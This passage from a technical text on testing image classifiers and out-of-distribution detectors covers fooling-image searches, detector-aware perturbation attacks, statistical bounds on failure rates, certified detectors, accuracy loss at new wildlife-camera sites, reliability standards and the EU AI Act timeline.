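The classifier was right on 99.97% of new examples, half of which were self-copying programs. Gupta and Adami then started from a string of nine instructions, either random or all the same, changed one instruction at a time, and kept each change that raised the classifier's confidence that the string could copy itself. All 1,560 runs reached 100% confidence within about 150 queries, but none found a real self-copying program. Most of the final strings differed from the nearest self-copying program in three or four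 instructions.

The high accuracy and the universal failure are consistent. The classifier wrongly accepted 2 of the 3,618 random non-copying strings in its test, or 0.055%. If that rate holds across all 5.43 trillion strings, the classifier would accept about 3 billion false ones, or some 83,000 for every real one. An estimate from two errors is very rough, but even a rate ten times lower would leave far more false strings than real ones for a confidence-guided search to find.

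Gupta and Adami conclude that every machine learning method shares this weakness, which goes further than their evidence. They tested seven kinds of model on one artificial problem, and random forests were slightly less vulnerable than the rest. They also say the experiment can only suggest a weakness in the chemical classifiers, which nobody has yet attacked in this way.

The same kind of search works on image classifiers. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black picture, changed one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and kept the changes that raised confidence in a chosen ImageNet class. After 50,000 queries per class, the median confidence was 98.0% on a ResNet-50, with only about 1% of the pixels changed, and 99.6% on a ViT, with about 4% changed. So fooling images are still easy to find on networks newer than AlexNet, even though such networks reject most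 randomly generated noise.

Gupta and colleagues then added a class for fooling images and retrained the networks to recognise it. With more queries, the search succeeded again. But they retrained only the last layer, so the result doesn't show that more thorough retraining would fail. They also looked only at confidence, so a separate OOD detector might have rejected these nearly black pictures.

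### When the search takes the detector into account

A search against a classifier may produce images that a detector catches, which can make the detector look better than it is. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured this effect for a detector that checks whether the classifier's answer is stable. The detector makes six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur or a rotation of two degrees, and records how often the label stays the same and how much the confidence changes.

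The attack changes each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, in whatever direction makes the right label less likely. The ordinary version does not take the detector into account. Kalita and Singh then added a second aim, to keep the wrong answer stable under the six changes, and varied its weight. The table shows the results for four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC for spotting attacked images | AUROC for spotting wrong answers among attacked images |
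| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (detector ignored) | 98% | 81% | 85% |
| 1 | 70% | 67% | 87% |
| 5 | 6% | 9% | 86% |

The detector's AUROC fell from 81% to 9%, but at that setting 94% of the attacks no longer changed the label. Most of the altered images it missed were therefore harmless, and it still ranked the few wrong answers well. An AUROC of 9% also means that the attacked images were unusually stable. A detector that flagged unusual stability would separate them with an AUROC of 91%, at least until the attacker adjusted again.

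Kalita and Singh conclude that this attack can fool the network or stay stable, but rarely both. The middle row is less reassuring, because with a weight of 1 the attack still changed 70% of the labels, and the detector's AUROC for attacked images dropped to 67%. They did not try stronger attacks of this kind and do not claim that the detector is robust.

The first row alone would have been a weak test in Mayo's sense. An attack designed without regard to the detector is unlikely to expose the detector's flaws, so surviving it is poor evidence that the detector has none.

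### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a tester draws $n$ images at random from those the system will meet, and the system handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Rates that make the result very unlikely are hard to believe, so we can look for the rate at which the probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

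The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 images without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 images without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and two failures raise it to about $6.3/n$.

The rule requires independent draws, and images from the same class are seldom independent. If a detector rejects all 5,879 images in NINCO, the hand-checked set described earlier, counting every image as a separate trial gives a limit of 0.05%. But detectors tend to fail on whole classes, as the one that accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals did. If a detector accepts or rejects each class as a whole, 92 pictures of fur seals provide no more information than one, and the test contains only 64 trials.

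Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle them with an effective number of trials,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of images per class and $\rho$ measures how alike the outcomes within a class are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

| Similarity within a class, $\rho$ | Effective trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
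| 0 | 5,879 | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | about 580 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 64 | 4.7% |

Even a little similarity makes the limit ten times higher, so a tester with a fixed budget should usually photograph more species rather than take more pictures of each. All three limits also assume that the classes are a random sample of the classes the system will be shown. NINCO uses difficult classes chosen from existing collections, so strictly speaking none of the limits applies to any particular camera.

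A directed search can't put an upper limit on the network's failure rate, whether or not it finds a failure. In Gupta and Adami's experiment, every directed search found a failure, while random testing found one in about 1,800 strings. The 27% that Attenberg and colleagues' workers achieved likewise measures how good people are at finding errors, not how often the classifier makes them.

When a directed search finds no faults, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the search can find them. A tester can measure this by running the same search on a system with known faults. Yoon and colleagues first tried their search on three detectors known to accept blurred and nearly uniform images, and it found such images. Lakkaraju and colleagues planted a fault by leaving dogs of most colours out of the training data. If a search finds nine of ten planted faults and nothing in the real system,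 that is decent evidence against faults of the planted kinds, but it would be weak evidence if the search had found only two of the ten.

A tester therefore needs both kinds of test. Random images from the site give an estimate of the failure rate, and the directed search can reveal kinds of failure too rare to appear among them. When the search finds a failure, the tester should collect new natural images of that kind to learn how common the failure is. If developers retrain the network on the counterexamples, they need new ones to check whether the retraining fixed the failure.

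### Certified detectors

Some methods replace the search with a proof. GOOD, the guaranteed detector in Yoon and colleagues' comparison, uses interval bound propagation, which calculates how much a network's output can change when each pixel may vary slightly.

Suppose a unit in the first layer computes $2a - b$, where the pixels $a$ and $b$ have values of 0.5 and 0.2 and each may change by up to 0.1. Then $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, so the unit's output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The next layer takes such ranges as its input, and repeating the calculation up to the logits gives an upper bound on the network's confidence. If this bound is below the threshold for an unfamiliar image, the system is guaranteed to reject every version of that image within the allowed changes.

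The ceiling may be much higher than any confidence the network can reach, because the calculation lets every unit take its extreme value at once. It may therefore be above the threshold, in which case it can't be used to prove that the network's confidence will stay below the threshold. The proof also covers only small pixel changes to the particular image, so a developer would be wrong to read "guaranteed" as a promise about unfamiliar images in general. Turning a house number by a few degrees changes many pixels a lot, and GOOD's AUROC for moved and rotated house numbers was 56.5%, the lowest of the 11 main detectors.

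Kalita and Singh offer a different sort of guarantee, about whether a label will survive the six mild changes. Let the margin be the gap between an image's two highest logits. For the label to change, a rival's logit must gain enough on the leading one to close the gap. If a change moves the logits by a vector $\Delta$, this can happen only if

$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2.$$

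An image with a margin of 5 whose logits move by a distance of 3 is safe, because $3\sqrt{2}$ is about 4.2, which is less than 5. To avoid making the six changes to every new image, Kalita and Singh measure the largest movement for each image in a separate set. With 99 images in this set and a permitted error of 5%, they take the 95th smallest value of $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ and certify any new image whose margin exceeds it.

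The guarantee is that at most 5% of all images will be both certified and unstable. It held in all 84 runs, which certified 23.2% of images on average. At that rate, the guarantee alone would allow about 22% of the certified images to be unstable (5% divided by 23.2%). The measured share was about 0.1%.

This guarantee takes little compute and needs no labels, but it doesn't show that the network's label is right or that the image is familiar. A network can be stable in calling an aeroplane a dog. The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same source as the ones used to set the limit. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the method certified less than 1% of images, so in that experiment it mostly withheld guarantees rather than giving false ones.

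### The objection that anything can be broken

One could object that if these searches can defeat almost any network with a few hundred or a few thousand queries, then defeating a particular one is no evidence about whether to use it. One could also object that a wildlife camera will never produce a black picture with scattered coloured dots.

The objection is right about some claims. A fooling image does not refute "the system accepts at most 2% of unlisted mammals photographed by our cameras", because that claim covers only photographs of unlisted mammals taken by those cameras.

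But many of the counterexamples showed ordinary scenes, such as a bus turned by 17 degrees, a vehicle in the middle of a dark road or a white dog. The workers in *Beat the Machine* mostly found real web pages, which the classifier would have been given sooner or later. Contrived inputs also matter if someone, such as a person hiding a knife from a scanner, gains by getting past the system, because an attacker needs only one image that works, however rare such images are in nature.

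Some networks and detectors are also easier to break than others. Under the same search for generated house numbers, CSI still had an AUROC of 89.3%, while the Mahalanobis detector's fell to 16.9%, although the two had scored almost the same on unmodified house numbers. Failures on artificial images can also point to failures on natural ones. For example, testing the Mahalanobis detector on photographs taken at sunset or under coloured lights would show whether its weakness for pink and cyan matters in practice.

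A developer shouldn't respond to each counterexample by excluding that kind of image from the claim, because a claim narrowed after every failure can never be falsified. If the people running the survey want to exclude photographs taken in fog, they should say so before the test and have some way to recognise fog when the cameras are running. Otherwise the system will go on labelling foggy photographs that the claim doesn't cover.

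## Deciding whether to rely on the network in use

Even a careful test uses images collected before the network is put to use, and the images the network receives later may differ from them. Some of the clearest measurements of how much accuracy can drop come from wildlife cameras.

### What happened at new sites

Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise empty photographs and 58 kinds of subject, mostly animal species. They used 2.98 million photographs from 18 camera studies in ten US states, with a random 90% for training and the other 10% for testing, so both sets came from the same studies. The network classified 96.8% of the test photographs correctly. They also tested it on four collections from places that were not in its training data.

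| Collection | Photographs | Accuracy | Right answer among the top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saskatchewan | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24 | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

A second network only distinguished empty photographs from those with an animal. Its accuracy was 97.3% on the familiar studies and between 90.6% and 94.1% on collections from South Africa, Tanzania and New Zealand. The two networks were almost equally accurate on familiar studies, so nobody could have predicted from those results that one would lose much less accuracy elsewhere. Tabak and colleagues suspect that changes in background cause much of the drop. Training on more studies improved accuracy at new sites.

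*Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O’Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) uses the fall from 97% to 36% as a main example. It reports no new experiment and leaves out the 91% in Saskatchewan, but the spread between the four collections supports its conclusion that the only true test for a particular use is one on data from that use. The network might have been good enough for a survey in Saskatchewan and nearly useless for one in Missouri, and the people running each survey could have found out only by labelling some of their own photographs. In the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think*, Murray warns that a wildlife classifier can perform badly while appearing sure of its answers, so its users may not notice.

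General-purpose AI models still have this problem. A conservation group in Colombia used ChatGPT to identify mammals in its camera photographs, and for one animal it suggested a species whose known range ends in Panama. In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) then gave GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, 10,000 photographs of vertebrate species that live in Colombia. It named the exact species for 9.5% of them, from 2.6% for amphibians to 18.9% for reptiles. It rated its confidence as high for only 1.5% of its answers and medium for 83.6%.

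Those accuracies are lower than they would be in a typical survey, because Paez Salamanca sampled evenly across genera, which gives rarely photographed species more weight. The instructions also required the model to name a species every time, so the study doesn't show how well it would do if it could decline to answer. A list of species known to live in the region would have caught the Panama mistake without any detection score.

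A medical network can fail on images that look ordinary. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a network trained to recognise collapsed lungs. Many of the images with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the network learned to use the tube as a cue. It could therefore miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. An OOD detector would probably not help, since an image without a tube resembles the many healthy lungs in the training data. Stanford HAI gives no error rates, but a hospital could measure the effect by reporting results for untreated patients separately.

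### Failure rates that a test set cannot establish

The acceptable error rate depends on the use. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares image classifiers with engineering standards for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment. Many of these standards use safety integrity levels, which set stricter reliability targets for functions whose failure would do more harm. The table shows the approximate failure rates allowed by IEC 61508, a standard that covers many industries.

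| Level | Equipment used occasionally | Equipment in continuous use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 failure in 10 uses | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 uses | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 uses | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 uses | 1 in 100 million hours |

The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 were wrong on more than one image in 100 even with five guesses, an error rate that would meet only the lowest level for occasional use. The levels for continuous use are far stricter. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a classifier would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to make at most one mistake in 1,000 hours, the lowest level in aviation. The lowest level for cars is a thousand times stricter.

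A test set of ordinary size can't show that a network is this reliable. By the $3/n$ rule, supporting even the aviation figure would take more than 100 million independent images classified without a mistake. A perfect score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would show only that the error rate was below about 0.006%, which could still mean two mistakes an hour at ten images a second. About 12% of the original labels are also wrong, so a network that classified every image correctly would not get a perfect score.

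These calculations treat every wrong label as a failure of the whole system, which is usually too pessimistic. In the braking simulation described earlier, some of the classifier's mistakes made no difference. Lohn points out that engineers can also build a reliable system from less reliable parts by combining independent components, letting a person intervene, or keeping the system out of difficult conditions such as snow. The components must be independent, though, and two networks trained on the same images may not be.

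Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, raise a further problem, which is that test images are rarely a random sample of the images in use. Suppose a network will meet $N$ possible images and the tester collects $n$ of them. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the network's getting it right, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of correctness across all the images. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then approximately

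$$E[\rho^2]\cdot\frac{N-n}{n}\cdot\sigma^2.$$

If the tester collects half of all possible images but slightly favours easy ones, with a $\rho$ of about 0.1, the squared error is about $\sigma^2/100$, the same as for a random sample of just 100 images. Real test sets contain a tiny fraction of all possible images, so $(N-n)/n$ is enormous and even a small correlation can make the estimate very inaccurate.

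Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that measured accuracies are probably far from the true ones. The formula supports only the weaker conclusion that they could be, because nobody can estimate $\rho$ from the test set alone. Goldman and Tsotsos also describe how some users can avoid this problem. A hospital can test a network on every X-ray it takes in a year, which is close to a random sample of its future X-rays if they don't change much from year to year. The result applies to other hospitals only if they take similar X-rays.

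### Measuring performance outside the tested conditions

An OOD detector can compensate for some of this uncertainty if the system can respond safely when an image is rejected, but Lohn argues that many systems can't. When the road looks unfamiliar, a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, so its developers need to know how well it will perform on unfamiliar images.

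To illustrate such measurements, Lohn damaged 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths, and tested five networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the damage increased, but which network did best depended on the kind of damage. Two VGG networks were relatively stable under changes in brightness, and Inception and Xception under noise. All five did worse when many small patches covered part of the picture than when one large patch covered about the same area, so falling snow might reduce accuracy more than a leaf on the lens.

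The networks are now old, and the experiment covers only known classes, but the approach works for any network. Lohn suggests dividing conditions into levels of unfamiliarity, then estimating how often each level will occur and how often the system will fail there. If level $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of the images and has an error rate $e_i$, the overall error rate is

$$\sum_i f_i e_i.$$

Suppose 90% of a wildlife survey's photographs show ordinary conditions, and the network misclassifies 3% of them. Another 9% show fog or snow, with an error rate of 15%, and the last 1% come from damaged cameras, with an error rate of 50%. The overall error rate is 4.6%. If fog and snow rise to 40% of photographs in winter and replace ordinary ones, the overall rate rises to 8.3%, even though the network and its accuracy in each condition are unchanged.

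### Average performance and the worst case

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks reward good average performance, but driving and many other jobs require a machine to match people's worst-case performance. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions. The essay compares this with text models that researchers had trained specifically to avoid bad outputs, which failed about once in 33,000 times (99.997% reliability).

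Several readers objected to the comparison. Few driving decisions are a matter of life and death, and a driver who drifts out of a lane can usually steer back, so people may make mistakes far more often than once in 10 billion decisions. Drivers also slow down when they see something they don't understand. Others noted that engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars around human mistakes. A network makes different mistakes, which those designs may not protect against.

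One reader suggested that existing networks could classify handwritten digits with at least 99.9999% accuracy if they declined to answer on the most confusing 0.2%. Another doubted that anyone knew how to do this, and the first proposed rejecting answers with a calibrated confidence below 90%. That might work for ambiguous digits, but demonstrating such accuracy would take about 3 million images classified without a mistake, and the usual test set has only 10,000.

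The essay is out of date in describing self-driving cars as stuck in "perpetual beta" and not yet in use on a large scale. By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

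An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 203, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The average may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

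Even this record is too short to settle the essay's comparison of death rates. At one death per 100 million miles, we would expect human drivers to have about 2.7 deaths over 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the $3/n$ rule would still allow a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as for human drivers. The figures also describe whole cars, with several kinds of sensor and many pieces of software, so we can't infer much from them about the reliability of any one image classifier.

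### Showing that accepted answers are right

For systems that can safely reject an image, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, set out what a developer should demonstrate:

1. The developer defines the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.
2. The detector accepts only images from that domain.
3. The detector accepts only images on which the network is certain. Since a network's confidence can be misleading, Cheng and colleagues suggest checking that the network is right on an image and gives the same answer when the image changes slightly.
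4. When the network is certain, its error rate is below a limit set in advance.

Every image is either rejected, which counts as a correct response, or belongs to a group with few errors, so the system as a whole stays within the error limit.

A system can be reliable on the answers it accepts even if its confidence scores are badly calibrated. Suppose two systems accept only answers with a confidence of about 90%. In the first, 99.9% of accepted answers are right, so it is badly calibrated but makes only one mistake in 1,000. In the second, exactly 90% are right, so it makes 100 times as many mistakes despite being perfectly calibrated. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers should measure the error rate among accepted images directly, and that work on calibration may be unnecessary for this purpose.

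The second requirement is too strict to meet literally. In the search for plausible outliers, every detector accepted at least one ordinary house number at the usual threshold. A developer can instead set a maximum acceptance rate for images from outside the domain and test separately whether the detector stays within it.

The error rate among accepted images also depends on what share of the incoming images show unlisted classes. In the invented wildlife survey, the system accepts 93% of photographs of listed species and mislabels 4% of those it accepts. It also accepts 14% of photographs of unlisted species. If 1% of the photographs at one site show unlisted species, 4.1% of the accepted answers are wrong. At a new site where 20% do, 7.5% are wrong. The system would therefore meet a 5% error limit at the first site but exceed it at the second.

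### Running the system

The first decision is where the system may operate, and someone should be able to check those limits. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a driving system approved only for Munich. A detector is unlikely to distinguish a street in Munich from one in another German city, so the car should use its location to enforce that limit and use the detector for unusual weather or objects. Similarly, a hospital can restrict a network to certain scanners by reading the scanner's identity from the image file.

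The team should then run the network on local images for a while without acting on its answers. A wildlife survey might do this for a full year to include snow, summer vegetation and young animals. People label a random sample of the photographs, and the team uses part of it to set the threshold and the rest to measure the error rates. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest that carmakers first install the sensors for driver assistance and collect data from ordinary use, including conditions outside the planned domain.

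Someone has to deal with the rejected images, and there may be more than expected. In the wildlife example, the system rejects 779 of every 10,000 photographs when 1% show unlisted species. At 30 seconds each, a biologist needs six and a half hours to check them. If fog pushes the rejection rate to 40%, checking takes more than 33 hours. The team should decide beforehand how to handle such a backlog. Survey photographs can safely stay unlabelled until someone has time, but waiting may be dangerous for an urgent scan, which needs a doctor on call whether or not the network accepts it. Lowering the threshold to clear the backlog would let through more of the images the detector is meant to stop.

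The system should keep every accepted image with its label, score, threshold, network version and date. People should regularly check a random sample of these images without seeing the network's answer first. Suppose a survey's staff measured 4% errors among accepted photographs before the survey began, and now check 300 a month. They would expect about 12 errors. If they investigate whenever they find 20 or more, they will have a false alarm in about one month in 50, and they will notice a doubling of the error rate in more than four months out of five. Rare labels that would trigger an important decision, such as an endangered species, need separate checks because few would appear in the random sample.

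The rejection rate is also useful to monitor because measuring it requires no labels. A sudden rise may mean that a camera has moved or its lens is dirty. A steady rate is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because the detector may be failing to reject a new kind of image.

Any change of camera, site, image processing or network calls for a new test. Tabak and colleagues' results show how much a new site can matter, and retraining with a different random seed can change a detector's performance even when accuracy stays the same. Users of an online model may not know that it has changed. Paez Salamanca notes that providers can update commercial models without saying what is different. A user can check for changes by submitting the same labelled images every month and comparing the answers.

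### Rules and standards in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest legal requirements, but those most relevant here do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* guide lists AI safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery among its high-risk uses. For high-risk systems, the Act requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale, but it sets no general limit on error rates.

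The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Because the other standards are unfinished, developers have little official guidance for now on how to demonstrate robustness.

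The amendment also changes which law applies to some products. Machinery now comes mainly under its own safety regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. For other products, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit requirements that overlap with existing law. The provisional deal provided for such a mechanism for medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, so the makers of a diagnostic network may not know the details until 2027.

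Aircraft and cars have long had software standards, DO-178C and ISO 26262, which Lohn used for the comparison of failure rates. Neither offers a simple pass mark for a neural network. DO-178C states that the likelihood of a software error can't be quantified in the way that random hardware failures can. ISO 26262 assigns safety levels based on how severe, likely and controllable a hazard is. A separate specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, followed in December 2024. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that lets makers of AI medical devices submit planned changes for advance approval, along with the tests they will run after each change.
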